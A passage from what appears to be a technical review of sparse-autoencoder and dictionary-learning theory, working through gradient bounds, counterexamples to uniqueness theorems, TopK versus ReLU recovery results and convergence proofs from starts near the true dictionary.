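Averaging over the samples gives α ≈ (k/n)m₂c² and γ ≈ (k/n)m₂c(2 − ℓ²). At the true dictionary, c and ℓ both equal 1, so α and γ are both (k/n)m₂ and the two terms cancel. Within distance δ of the atom, α and γ differ by a fraction of order δ.

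The other atoms and the bias contribute the rest, and bounding their effect produces the conditions on k². Relative to k/n, there are two main contributions:

- Terms with two other atoms from the same sample. There are about k² such pairs, and each term carries at least one inner product of size at most about δ + μ. Together they are at most of order k²(δ + μ).
- Terms in which one other atom appears with a coefficient that is not small. Added up over the whole dictionary, they form a long vector, but its length grows only like √n times the spectral norm of A, because the atoms point in different directions. This gives a bound of order k√(2δ + μ + 1/n).

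Both go to zero under the theorem's conditions. The expected gradient is α(Wᵢ − Aᵢ) + (α − γ)Aᵢ + eᵢ, plus the error from the replacement, and each part is small compared with k/n.

The second bound is probably too pessimistic. Some of its terms come from the reconstruction, and others, with opposite signs, come from the target y. When the atoms are perpendicular and the weights are exact, the two groups cancel except for a remainder proportional to the bias. The proof bounds them separately, which leads to the condition that k be much smaller than √n.

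In the earlier example with 25 atoms, δ = 0.05 and μ = 0.002, the first bound is 625 × 0.052 = 32.5, more than 30 times the yardstick, so it is uninformative. The bound would fall to 0.1 only if δ + μ were 0.00016, and a large dictionary with coherence that low needs about 39 million dimensions.

### What a small gradient leaves open

A gradient near zero does not show which way descent moves. The gradient term that pulls a weight vector back to its atom, α(Wᵢ − Aᵢ), has norm at most about (k/n)m₂δ, and the bound on the remaining terms is at least k² times as large. The theorem therefore allows descent to move the weights towards the atoms, away from them, or sideways.

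For the same reason, the theorem has no useful converse. If the gradient is exactly zero at some W in the ball, the decomposition gives a bound on ‖Wᵢ − Aᵢ‖ that is larger than δ, the distance assumed at the start. Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) aimed for a converse in an earlier version of the same work, *Critical Points Of An Autoencoder Can Provably Recover Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*. They reported that for the ordinary loss γ was smaller than α by a factor of n, and they changed the loss to compensate. The network had to reproduce y multiplied by a factor of order n, and the loss included two extra terms, one with a negative weight. For this loss they proved that any zero of the simplified gradient within a fixed distance of A acts almost like A on sparse vectors, once each weight vector is rescaled to length 1. The later version drops the modified loss and the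 converse, and finds α and γ equal to leading order.

A small gradient doesn't guarantee a low loss either. Suppose there is one atom, the bias is zero, and the weight vector has length 1 and cosine similarity 0.01 with the atom. The unit fires whenever the atom occurs, and its gradient is only 1% of m₂k/n. But the loss is within 0.01% of that of a network that always outputs zero.

A unit that never fires has a gradient of exactly zero, whatever its weights are. The theorem rules this out with its condition on a₁, which makes every unit fire when its atom is present. Anyone who measures gradients in practice has to check separately that the units fire.

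The bias also causes trouble at the dictionary itself. If atom i occurs alone with strength x and Wᵢ = Aᵢ, the gradient is

−β(2x − β)Aᵢ.

For x = 1 and β = 0.4, a typical value from the example with 25 atoms, the gradient is −0.64Aᵢ per activation. Gradient descent therefore lengthens the weight vector to make up for the shrinkage. The gradient in the theorem is small only because the theorem's β tends to zero as the dictionary grows.

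The theorem also fixes the bias at a value that depends on quantities a trainer does not know, but most people train the bias. When the atoms are nearly perpendicular, the derivative of the loss with respect to bᵢ at the true dictionary is about −βk/n, so training would raise the bias towards zero until interference starts to activate the stray units.

### The simulations

Rangamani and colleagues tested the theorem on random Gaussian dictionaries with n from 256 to 4,096 atoms, using 5,000 samples with coefficients uniform between 1 and 10. One version of the paper gives the dimension as 100, and another version with the same numbers gives it as 50. They used a factor of 0.3 in the bias instead of 2. They measured the average gradient at 200 random points, with every column at distance 1/(2n²ᵖ) from the atoms, and compared its norm with n^(p−1), which is k/n.

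The ratios below come from dividing their gradient norms by k/n.

| k = nᵖ | n = 256 | n = 1,024 | n = 4,096 | Atoms per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | about 1 |
| p = 0.1 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | about 2 |
| p = 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 5 to 12 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16 to 64 |

The theorem predicts that the ratio of the gradient norm to k/n goes to zero as n grows. Rangamani and colleagues note that the gradient norm is of the same order as k/n and falls as n grows, and they take this as confirmation. But k/n also falls as n grows, so a falling norm doesn't show that the ratio falls. Ratios between 1 and 5 are not large, because the bound includes the factor m₂, which is 37 for these coefficients. At p = 0.1, though, the ratio rises by a factor of three.

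That rise doesn't contradict the theorem, because these simulations mostly fall outside its conditions. The coherence was about n^(−0.1), so k²μ goes to zero only if p is below 0.05. For p = 0.01 and p = 0.02, the two settings that clearly qualify, n is so small that nᵖ never exceeds 1.2, and each sample contains about one atom. Even at p = 0.1 and n = 4,096, nᵖ is only 2.3. The simulations that meet the coherence condition therefore hardly test the interference between atoms, which most of the proof deals with. The distance from the atoms, δ = n^(−2p), also fails the theorem's conditions, because k²δ equals 1 for every n instead of going to zero.

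The 5,000 samples were also too few at the largest size. With 4,096 atoms and one atom per sample, each atom occurs in 1.2 samples on average, and about 30% of atoms never occur. An average over one or two samples is a poor estimate of an expected gradient.

The smallest gradients in the table probably come from failures in which the units are silent. At p = 0.5 and n = 1,024, each sample has 32 atoms, and the bias is about −26 even with the factor 0.3. No coefficient exceeds 10, and interference rarely makes up the difference, so almost no unit fires. At p = 0.3 and n = 256, where we also suspected silent units, the loss fell slightly and then rose as Rangamani and colleagues moved away from the dictionary.

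That observation comes from a second experiment, in which they plotted the loss along random lines through the dictionary. For p = 0.01 and p = 0.1, both the loss and the gradient norm fell steadily towards the dictionary in every direction they checked, which they took as a sign that the dictionary lies at the bottom of a well. Random lines are weak evidence for this, because each one measures roughly the average curvature over all the weights, and even the smallest of these networks has more than 10,000. If the loss fell in a few directions away from the dictionary and rose in the rest, almost every random line would still look like a well.

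The later version adds a more direct test. Rangamani and colleagues started gradient descent far from the dictionary and stopped when the gradient norm had dropped to 0.002% of its initial value. The average distance between weights and atoms fell by 96.9% to 99.4%, with larger reductions for larger n. If gradient descent had met a downhill direction away from the dictionary, it would have followed it, whereas a random line would not. The runs used p = 0.05 and p = 0.1, again with one or two atoms per sample. The percentages are relative to the starting distance, so they don't give the final distance.

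### Is there a local minimum nearby?

Mukherjee's doctoral thesis, *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2020), makes the same claim that the gradient is small, and still relies on the experiments for the claim that there is a local minimum. According to *Benefits of Jointly Training Autoencoders* (2019), Rangamani and colleagues were the first to characterize the loss surface of autoencoder training. The later convergence proof by Nguyen and colleagues shows more than that the gradient is small, but it applies to a training procedure that lowers the ReLU bias as it runs, so it does not describe the loss with one fixed bias.

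For samples with one atom each, a short calculation settles the question. Suppose the bias keeps every stray unit silent. Then only unit i fires on a sample xAᵢ, and each weight vector has its own separate loss. Write Wᵢ = ℓAᵢ + u, with u perpendicular to Aᵢ. The squared error on this sample is

(x(ℓ² − 1) − βℓ)² + (ℓx − β)²‖u‖².

The second term is smallest at u = 0, so the weight vector points exactly along the atom. The first term, averaged over x, has a minimum at some ℓ greater than 1. If every coefficient is 1 and β = 0.4, the minimum is at ℓ = 1.22 and the loss there is zero. The argument works whenever 1.62a₂μ < β < a₁, because ℓ never needs to exceed 1.62. So the dictionary itself, whose columns have length 1, is not a minimum, but there is a local minimum near it with the right directions and longer vectors.

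With two or more atoms per sample, the learned weights no longer point exactly along the atoms, even if the atoms are perpendicular. Suppose Wᵢ = ℓAᵢ for every unit, and let ρ = x(ℓ² − 1) − βℓ be the error in one coefficient. When atoms i and j occur together, the gradient for unit i has an average component of E[ρ](2ℓm − β) along Aⱼ and E[ρ(2ℓx − β)] along Aᵢ. Both are zero only if ρ averages to zero and is uncorrelated with x, which is impossible when the coefficients vary and β is positive, so no common rescaling of the atoms is a stationary point. For a small bias, E[ρ] is negative at the length that balances the component along Aᵢ, so gradient descent gives each weight vector a small positive component along every other atom. The total tilt is of order (k/√n)(β/m), which is small when k is well below √n, but more data does not eliminate it.

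## Checking whether the lowest loss belongs to the true dictionary

Even if the dictionary lies near a local minimum, training may prefer other weights whose loss is equally low or lower. Such weights always exist when the network has at least 2d tied ReLU units, no bias and no sparsity penalty. Take any orthonormal basis q₁, …, q_d of the input space, and point one unit along each qᵢ and another along each −qᵢ. For an input y, the two units of a pair together output

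ReLU(qᵢᵀy)qᵢ − ReLU(−qᵢᵀy)qᵢ = (qᵢᵀy)qᵢ,

and these terms add up to y. The loss is therefore zero on every input, whatever the atoms are. Any further units can have zero weights.

The basis was arbitrary, so rotating it gives a continuous family of weight matrices with zero loss, and almost none of them has a unit aligned with any atom. At d = 4,096 the construction needs 8,192 units, and sparse autoencoders for language models are usually wider than that. Untied networks have an even larger family of zero-loss solutions, because any invertible matrix and its inverse can replace the orthonormal basis.

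The one visible defect of these solutions is that about d units fire on each sample, while the true dictionary would need only k. The squared loss doesn't measure the number of active units, so it can't be used to distinguish these solutions from the true dictionary.

### Three theorems about dictionaries without positive overlaps

Cui and colleagues nevertheless claim that the true dictionary minimises this loss, and in one case that it is the only minimiser. Their network has tied weights, no bias and no penalty. They assume that n > d and that the entries of the code are nonnegative, independent and identically distributed, each being zero with probability S.

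| Theorem | Conditions | Claim about W = A, with zero columns if M > n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M ≥ n; atoms form "digons" or "polygons" | a minimiser at every S |
| 2 | M ≥ n; no two atoms have a positive inner product; S → 1 | a minimiser, and the codes come back exactly |
| 3 | M = n; otherwise as in Theorem 2 | the only minimiser, up to order |

A digon is a pair of opposite atoms. For the polygons, the proof uses groups of p atoms whose pairwise inner products all equal −1/(p − 1). These groups are regular simplices, such as a triangle with atoms 120° apart or a tetrahedron. A regular pentagon doesn't qualify, because its neighbouring corners have an inner product of 0.31.

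The second theorem is sound to leading order. When S is close to 1, a sample contains no atom with probability Sⁿ, one atom with probability nSⁿ⁻¹(1 − S), and several with a probability of order (1 − S)². On a one-atom sample, ReLU removes the interference, as it does in the triangle, and the reconstruction is exact. The loss at the true dictionary therefore vanishes faster than 1 − S, and no network can have a loss below zero.

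That limit is severe because the average number of atoms per sample, n(1 − S), has to be well below 1. If it is 0.1, then 90% of samples are empty, and about 5% of the nonempty samples still contain two or more atoms. If it is 25, fewer than one sample in a billion contains exactly one atom. The theorem's claim that the codes are recovered for arbitrary x also holds only for codes with one atom.

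The uniqueness claim in the third theorem is false. Let the atoms be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with M = n = 4. No two atoms have a positive inner product, so the conditions hold. These atoms are a basis with its negatives, and every rotation of them also has zero loss on all codes, sparse or not. After a 45° rotation, each original atom activates two units equally, and no unit matches any atom. The same thing happens whenever n = 2d, the largest number of atoms the conditions allow, because only a basis with its negatives reaches that number.

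Uniqueness can also fail with fewer than 2d units. For the triangle with M = n = 3, set W = −√2A. The sample A₁ then gives its own unit a negative input and each of the other two an input of √2/2. The output is

(√2/2)(−√2)(A₂ + A₃) = −(A₂ + A₃) = A₁.

So weights that point exactly away from the atoms also have zero loss on every one-atom sample. The same construction works for any simplex of three or more atoms, with √(p − 1) in place of √2.

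The paper's appendix contains no condition that excludes these cases. Its uniqueness proof works through an example with two perpendicular atoms in the plane, then extends the result to every dictionary without proving it. The example has n = d, which the assumption n > d rules out.

### The true dictionary on denser codes

Theorem 1 is the strongest claim because it covers every sparsity level, but it fails for the triangle with M = 4. A four-unit network built from a basis and its negatives has zero loss on all codes, while the true dictionary with a zero column added does not. For the code (1, 1, 0), the true dictionary returns half of y, so the squared error is a quarter of y's squared length. The error is the same fraction of the squared length for any input more than 30° from every atom.

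An extra unit isn't necessary for the counterexample. If all weights equal the atoms and we lengthen them together, so that the output becomes tŷ, the loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = E Σᵢ≠ⱼ zᵢzⱼ⟨Aᵢ, Aⱼ⟩ at t = 1.

When no inner product is positive, this rate is never positive, and it is negative if two units that are not perpendicular sometimes fire together. In the triangle, two units fire together whenever two atoms occur with similar strengths. Lengthening the weights then lowers the loss, so the true dictionary is not a stationary point. Theorem 1 still holds only for dictionaries made of opposite pairs and perpendicular atoms. For these dictionaries, opposite units never fire together and the loss is zero on every code.

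In their proof, Cui and colleagues show that the reconstruction error averages to zero over the samples and mistakenly treat this as equivalent to a zero gradient. The gradient multiplies each error by the activations before averaging. In the triangle, the errors for the codes (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) sum to zero, but each sample still pushes the weights of its two active units up.

### Wrong codes at zero loss

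Cui and colleagues use their closed-form solution to explain two failures they call feature shrinking and feature vanishing. In their example of shrinking, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The code (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) gives y = (0.5, 0.2), and the network returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second atom was the strongest in the sample, but a researcher reading the hidden units would conclude that the first was. Feature vanishing is the more extreme case, in which the activation of an atom that is present drops to zero. In their example, the triangle code (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) comes back as (0.3, 0, 0).

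The reconstruction in the shrinking example is perfect, but opposite atoms cancel inside y, so no encoder could restore their coefficients without further assumptions about the codes. The information is lost here when the language model superposes the concepts, before the vector reaches any autoencoder.

Their fourth theorem measures the discrepancy between what training minimises and what a researcher wants. With W = A, let r = x − z be the error in the code. The error in the reconstruction is then Ar, and

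‖Ar‖² − ‖r‖² = rᵀ(AᵀA − I)r.

In the shrinking example, r = (0, 0.8, 0.8), so the squared code error is 1.28 and the squared reconstruction error is 0. In the vanishing example, these errors are 0.50 and 0.03.

To narrow this gap, Cui and colleagues propose a reweighted sparse autoencoder, which multiplies each of the d coordinates of the reconstruction error by a positive weight γᵥ before squaring. AᵀA in the formula becomes AᵀΓ²A, where Γ is the diagonal matrix of weights. They recommend weights near 1 for coordinates that mostly carry one atom and smaller weights for coordinates that mix several. Since nobody knows which coordinates mix atoms, they use each coordinate's variance, raised to a power α, as a proxy.

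Reweighting cannot remove the ambiguity, because a squared error with positive weights is zero exactly when the unweighted error is. Every rotated basis therefore still has zero loss. In the shrinking example Ar = 0, so changing the weights has no effect. AᵀΓ²A cannot equal the identity, because its rank is at most d and the identity has rank n. The rule for choosing weights also comes from a matrix in which each atom has its own weight, although the weights apply to the input coordinates.

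The experiments still show some benefit from reweighting. On synthetic data with 200 atoms in 20 dimensions, the reweighted network with 200 ReLU units recovered the codes with less error when the samples were dense, and it reconstructed y about as well. The average number of atoms that activate a given unit also fell as the codes became sparser, which Cui and colleagues read as support for their theorems. But the theorems do not apply to this dictionary, because 200 atoms is five times the limit of 2d = 40, so many pairs must have positive inner products.

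Cui and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on the language model Pythia-160M, with K = 32 and 32 times as many units as inputs. They scored each unit by asking one language model to describe what its strongest inputs have in common, and another to predict from the description whether new inputs would activate it. With α = 1, prediction accuracy rose in all 12 layers, by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points, with an average of 3.8. With α = 0.5, the average gain was about 1.4 points, and two layers got slightly worse. The score does not test whether units match the atoms, and units that are easier to describe may still not match them. In their ICLR 2026 slides, Cui and colleagues summarise the theory as showing that sparse autoencoders fail unless the true features are extremely sparse. By the calculations above, even extreme sparsity does not single out the atoms for this particular loss.

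### What a bias, a penalty or a TopK limit adds

Each of the usual sparsity devices raises the loss when an atom is spread over several units. The smallest example is the plane with four atoms, (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), and the single sample y = (1, 0). The table shows the loss for units aligned with the atoms and for the same units rotated by 45°, with weights of length 1 in both cases.

| Addition to the plain loss | Units along the atoms | Units rotated by 45° |
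|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Bias fixed at −0.1 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| ℓ1 penalty with λ = 0.1, no bias | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| TopK with K = 1 | 0 | 0.250 |
| TopK with K = 2 | 0 | 0 |

A fixed negative bias shrinks every active unit, so the rotated solution incurs the shrinkage twice. This favors the true dictionary only while the bias stays fixed. If training can change the bias, the bias can return to zero, where both solutions again have zero loss.

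With untied weights, an ℓ1 penalty λΣzᵢ works only if the decoder columns have a fixed length, since the network could otherwise shrink its activations and lengthen the columns. Suppose k = 25 perpendicular atoms, each with a coefficient of 1, occur in d = 4,096 dimensions. The true units have a total activation of 25, while a randomly rotated basis has a total of about 0.8√(dk), or 255. The penalty therefore favours the true dictionary over a typical rotation as long as k is below about 0.64d.

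The true dictionary does not always have the lowest penalised loss. Suppose atom 2 occurs only together with atom 1, the two are perpendicular, and all coefficients equal 1. The true pair of units has a total activation of 2 whenever both atoms are present. If we replace the second unit with one along A₁ + A₂, scaled to length 1, the total falls to 1.41, the reconstruction remains exact, and the loss on samples with atom 1 alone is unchanged. The minimum of the penalised loss therefore merges the two atoms. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) cites this result as known for two nested features. This merging is one source of the failure that interpretability researchers call absorption.

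Spare units can also give a wrong dictionary a lower loss than the true one, even without nesting. The sum of two different unit vectors is always shorter than 2, so whenever two atoms occur together, a spare unit along their sum can replace the part of the code they share and give the same reconstruction with lower total activation. If an ideal solver computes the codes, the true dictionary padded with unused columns is never the minimiser of the ℓ1 objective unless atoms always occur alone. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves a related result for concepts that occupy several dimensions. In that setting, a dictionary with one column per axis, plus spare copies, is not a local minimiser, because rotating a spare copy lowers the loss.

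When there are no spare columns, whether the true dictionary has the lowest loss depends on how the atoms occur together. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* gives a condition for local optimality that links the cosine similarities between dictionary elements to the joint distribution of their activations. The vector of similarities must lie in a certain convex hull. Sparse, independent features meet this condition. Two features that are never both inactive can fail it if their directions are similar, since one element can then represent both fairly well. In training runs with two-element dictionaries at different angles, the features were stable only where the condition held.

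The answer is clearest with a **TopK limit** of K = 1, where only one unit can contribute to the output. Perfect reconstruction of a one-atom sample then requires W_j(W_jᵀAᵢ) = Aᵢ for some unit j with a positive input, so W_j = Aᵢ. If every atom sometimes occurs alone, every network with zero loss on those samples has a unit exactly along each atom. Positive inner products between atoms do not change this, because an atom's own unit always receives the largest input. Cui and colleagues remark that the same is true for larger K, but then a unit with a positive overlap can stay active alongside the right one and make the reconstruction inaccurate.

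The limit K on the number of active units has to suit the data. With K = 2 in the plane, the rotated solution returns. With K too small, the true dictionary is no longer a minimum. Suppose K = 1 and two perpendicular atoms sometimes occur together, with x₁ > x₂. On those samples only the first unit is active, and the squared error is ‖y‖² − (W₁ᵀy)². Turning W₁ by a small angle ε towards A₂ lowers this error by about 2x₁x₂ε. On samples with atom 1 alone, the error rises by only x₁²ε², which is much smaller. Descent therefore moves W₁ away from A₁ and mixes in a little of A₂. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) states the general lesson in its subtitle, that an incorrect L0 (the number of active units) leads to incorrect features.

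### A penalty too weak to matter

Plascencia tested whether training with an ℓ1 penalty reaches the true dictionary. The data used 256 random atoms in 64 dimensions, with coefficients between 1 and 2 and about eight atoms per sample when no features were nested. The networks were untied, with ReLU units, a trained bias and decoder columns of length 1. In 200 training runs covering ten combinations of penalty, nesting and width, no network recovered the whole dictionary at a cosine similarity of 0.95, and none merged two nested atoms by the test's strict definition.

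Reconstruction was nearly perfect in every case, but the median cosine between an atom and its best-matching unit was only 0.47 to 0.73, and at most 3.6% of atoms on average had a match above 0.95. Of the five penalties compared at 256 units, λ = 0.003 gave the best match, and a stronger one made it worse. Doubling the number of units from 256 to 512 helped more than any change of penalty, but still left more than 96% of atoms unmatched. Doubling the training time changed almost nothing, and neither did training on small random batches. Plascencia ran another 3,300 fits with such batches, over the full grid of 165 combinations, and none recovered the dictionary.

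Between 23% and 48% of units fired on a typical sample, which is at least 75 units in every setting. That is more than the 64 input dimensions, which suggests that the networks learned to reconstruct almost any vector, much as a basis with its negatives can.

Plascencia concludes that trained autoencoders need not reach the minimum of the exact sparse-coding objective, in which an ideal solver chooses the codes. But the autoencoder has a different objective, because it computes its codes in a single pass. At the true dictionary with tied weights, interference at each unit would have a standard deviation of about 0.5, while the coefficients are between 1 and 2. The resulting reconstruction errors would be far larger than the penalty, which for perfect codes is at most about 0.12 per sample even at the strongest setting, λ = 0.01. So with this encoder, the dense solutions may well have a lower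 loss than the true dictionary. If so, longer training would not help, and a better optimiser might find a solution with an even lower loss that is just as far from the true atoms.

### Minima that mix atoms

Recovery can fail because another solution has a lower loss than the true dictionary, or because gradient descent gets stuck at a poor solution. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyses these poor solutions for untied networks without a bias. Its framework also covers transcoders and crosscoders, which use the same architecture but reconstruct other activations of the language model.

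They first replace the loss by its one-atom part,

L̃ = Σᵢ ωᵢ‖Aᵢ − Dσ(EAᵢ)‖²,

where E is the encoder matrix, D the decoder, and ωᵢ the probability that atom i occurs alone times the mean square of its coefficient. They prove that L̃ differs from the full loss by at most n²C(1 − S)² when 1 − S ≤ 1/n, where C is the largest squared error on any sample. At the edge of that range the bound equals C and is empty, so the approximation is useful only when 1 − S is well below 1/n, as in Cui and colleagues' limit.

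Next they fix an activation pattern, which specifies which units fire on which atoms. Within one pattern, each activation is linear in the encoder, and the output is linear in E for fixed D and linear in D for fixed E. The squared error is then biconvex, meaning convex in each matrix separately, so the whole loss is piecewise biconvex, with one piece for each pattern. It need not be convex in both matrices together. With one unit in one dimension, the loss is (1 − DE)², which is zero at (D, E) = (2, ½) and (½, 2) but 0.32 halfway between them. The result also depends on untied weights, since with tied weights the output is quadratic in W.

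Tang and colleagues give two results about the lowest loss. First, L̃ is zero exactly when Aᵢ = Dσ(EAᵢ) for every atom. When M > n, this system has many solutions, including some without a single correct direction. Second, setting the weights equal to the atoms gives a loss of at most n²μ₊² Σωᵢ, where μ₊ is the largest inner product between two atoms. They describe this as near zero, but a network that always outputs zero has a loss of Σωᵢ, so the bound is informative only if μ₊ is below 1/n. In their benchmark, where n = 1,000 and μ₊ = 0.1, the bound is 10,000 times the loss of a network that always outputs zero.

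The theorem on spurious minima is about partial minima, points where the loss can't be lowered by changing D alone, or by changing E alone without changing the activation pattern. Tang and colleagues claim that if some encoder produces a pattern in which each atom activates exactly one unit and some unit responds to several atoms, that pattern has a partial minimum with positive loss. In their example, the atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with equal weights ω = 1. One unit has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder weights (½, ½), the other is dead, and the loss is 1.

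Gradient descent can sometimes escape a partial minimum because it changes both matrices at once. With plain ReLU in this example, setting the dead unit's encoder and decoder weights to ε(1, −1) makes it fire on the first atom only and lowers the loss to about 1 − 2ε². The original example uses ReLU with K = 1, which prevents this escape because the new unit's activation is always smaller than the large unit's, so it is never selected.

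The theorem is also false in general. Suppose the two atoms have unequal weights ω₁ and ω₂, and one unit with positive encoder weights (a, b) and decoder weights (g, h) responds to both. The encoder is optimal only if g/h = a/b, and the decoder only if g/h = ω₁a/(ω₂b), so both can be optimal only if ω₁ = ω₂. If ω₁ ≠ ω₂, the unit drifts towards the atom with the larger weight until it no longer fires on the other. The published proof fails because, in computing the encoder gradient, it replaces each atom in a sum by that atom's inner product with the encoder weights. This shows only that the gradient has no component along those weights.

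In a corrected version, a unit that responds to a group of atoms is at a partial minimum if its decoder vector is an eigenvector of Σωᵢ AᵢAᵢᵀ, summed over the group, and also has a positive inner product with every atom in the group. If all the atoms in the group have positive inner products with one another, the top eigenvector always meets both conditions. These spurious minima are therefore a concern for concepts with similar directions, and much less of one for perpendicular concepts.

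The same eigenvectors are optimal when there are too few units. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) studies data from two sources with n atoms each. As the data approach one atom per sample, the atoms themselves minimise the loss to leading order if there are enough units. With fewer than 2n units, each optimal weight vector is the top eigenvector of a matrix summed over the atoms assigned to that unit. The global minimum then has units that mix atoms, so better optimisation would not separate the atoms.

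### Which activation found the atoms

Tang and colleagues compared activations on a benchmark of 1,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, with 16,000 hidden units and about 10 atoms per sample. They counted an atom as found if some encoder direction matched it above 0.95.

| Network | Atoms found | Mean best match |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0.205 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0.237 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 0.983 |
| BatchTopK (shares the limit across a batch) | 84.8% | 0.981 |

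Sixteen thousand random unit vectors would reach a mean best match of about 0.15, so the ReLU network learned almost nothing about the atoms. This is possible under the loss because the network has 16,000 units, more than ten times the 1,536 needed for a basis and its negatives. In a separate comparison, TopK networks found all the atoms at K = 32, 93.9% at K = 64 and 86.7% at K = 128. That fits the calculation in the plane, where rotated solutions become possible again when the limit is well above the number of atoms present.

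These runs do not support the idea that recovery improves as samples approach one atom each. The benchmark has 1 − S = 0.01, ten times the largest value the approximation theorem allows. When the sparsity was varied, TopK found 82.2% of atoms with five atoms per sample and 98.8% with 100, although performance dropped at 50. The 100-atom setting is labelled 0.1, which must be the probability that an atom is active, because the results labelled 0.01 are identical to those of the main experiment, where that probability is 0.01. Tang and colleagues described the 0.1 setting as the sparse end, but it is denser than the main experiment.

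The proposed remedy, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that pulls some encoder and decoder vectors towards known atoms. With 100 of the 1,000 atoms supplied, TopK's recovery of the others rose from 84.9% to 87.6%. In a separate table, recovery for ReLU networks rises from 0% to 85.5%, but the mean best match is only 0.292. With 85.5% of atoms above the threshold, that mean implies a threshold below 0.35, rather than the usual 0.95. At 0.95, anchoring left ReLU recovery at 0%.

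Tang and colleagues also trained an autoencoder with 131,072 units on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and reinitialised its dead units after 5,000 steps. The final loss was lower than without reinitialisation, which they take as evidence that it helps training escape partial minima. But reinitialisation also gives the network more working units, which would lower the loss even if no such minima existed.

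## Proving convergence from a start close to the dictionary

Many wrong weight matrices have a loss as low as the true dictionary's, so a proof that gradient descent finds the dictionary has to restrict where descent starts. The proofs in this section assume that it starts from weights close to every atom. They require only that each update point roughly towards the dictionary, which need not be a minimum of the loss.

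### The correlation argument

Let z be one weight vector, z* its atom, and z⁺ = z − ηg the result of one update with step size η. Arora and colleagues call the direction g correlated with z* if

⟨g, z − z*⟩ ≥ α‖z − z*‖² + β‖g‖² − ε

for some positive α and β and a small error ε. The squared distance after the update is

‖z⁺ − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² − 2η⟨g, z − z*⟩ + η²‖g‖².

Substituting the first line into the second, with η at most 2β, gives

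‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ (1 − 2αη)‖z − z*‖² + 2ηε.

Each step multiplies the squared distance by a constant below 1 and adds a constant. The squared distance therefore falls geometrically toward an error floor of ε/α, where the two effects balance.

The direction g does not have to be the gradient of any function. If the codes were known, the squared error would be a convex function of the weights, with its minimum at the dictionary, and would be easy to minimize by gradient descent. Because the codes are unknown, Arora and colleagues treat their update as an approximation to this function's gradient, and the approximation error becomes ε.

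Their method estimates the codes with one matrix multiplication and a hard threshold, z = threshold(Wᵀy), and then moves the weights along −g, where

gᵢ = E[(Wz − y) · sign(zᵢ)].

With unlimited samples, the alternating method converges from a start within a small multiple of 1/log d of every atom until each weight vector is within a distance of order k/d of its atom. Earlier analyses of such methods needed a start within 1/poly(d) of the atoms, a region so small that the problem is essentially convex.

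### Tied weights and three kinds of data

An autoencoder with tied weights follows a different update because each weight vector is also an encoder row. Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2019) extended the argument to this case in *On the Dynamics of Gradient Descent for Autoencoders*, the published version of the paper whose support theorem appeared earlier. Their procedure takes a gradient step on the expected loss, then rescales each weight vector to length 1. It treats the derivative of the activation as 1 when a unit fires and 0 when it does not.

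They treat three models of the data. In a Gaussian mixture, each sample is one atom with coefficient 1 plus noise, so the atoms are cluster centres and k = 1. The other two are the signed and nonnegative sparse codes from before. In all three, the theorem has the form

‖W⁺ − A‖²_F ≤ (1 − τ)‖W − A‖²_F + c,

where ‖·‖²_F adds up the squared distances over all atoms and τ lies between ½ and 1.

| Data | Activation | Bias | Step size | Added error c |
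|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | Hard threshold at ½ | 0 | order n | negligible for large d |
| Gaussian mixture | ReLU | divided by a constant at each step | order n | negligible for large d |
| Signed code | Hard threshold at a₁/2 | 0 | order n/k | order nk²/d² |
| Nonnegative code | Hard threshold at a₁/2 | 0 | order n/k | order k³/n |
| Nonnegative code | ReLU | divided by a constant at each step | order n/k | order k³/n |

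The step size is very large, but each atom occurs in only a fraction p = k/n of samples, so its average gradient is smaller by the same factor. For signed codes, the added error gives a final distance of order k/d per atom, the same as for Arora and colleagues' update.

### The signed case, step by step

Let λᵢ = ⟨Wᵢ, Aᵢ⟩ and, as before, r = ŷ − y. With the support fixed, the gradient for a unit that fires is the sum of a decoder term, tᵢr, and an encoder term, ⟨Wᵢ, r⟩y.

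Near the dictionary the hard threshold finds the right support with high probability, so the proof can fix the support and average over the signed coefficients, which have mean 0 and variance 1. Products of two different coefficients then average to zero. The part of the decoder term that comes from atom i itself is

λᵢ(λᵢWᵢ − Aᵢ),

which, for a step of the right size, moves Wᵢ towards Aᵢ. The corresponding part of the encoder term is ⟨Wᵢ, λᵢWᵢ − Aᵢ⟩Aᵢ. This is zero because Wᵢ has length 1. Rescaling the weights after every step thus removes the main complication of tying them.

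**What the other atoms leave behind.** The other atoms in the sample contribute interference. Close to the dictionary, its average is about

2(k/n) Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, Aⱼ⟩Aⱼ,

half from each term. The matrix AAᵀ stretches vectors by at most a factor of order n/d, so this sum has a length of order k/d. It is the source of the error floor.

The published proof derives only half of it, because Nguyen and colleagues set E[xⱼ²] to zero for active atoms other than i when averaging over the coefficients, although its value is 1. For random supports, the missing terms are also of order k/d, so the theorem's bound keeps the same form.

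**The descent inequality.** The average gradient is now

gᵢ = pλᵢ(Wᵢ − Aᵢ) + v,

where v contains the interference and a small term along Wᵢ. Expanding ‖v‖² = ‖gᵢ − pλᵢ(Wᵢ − Aᵢ)‖² and rearranging gives the exact identity

2⟨gᵢ, Wᵢ − Aᵢ⟩ = pλᵢ‖Wᵢ − Aᵢ‖² + ‖gᵢ‖²/(pλᵢ) − ‖v‖²/(pλᵢ).

This is the correlation condition, with ε proportional to ‖v‖². With a step size ζ of at most 1/(pλᵢ), one update gives

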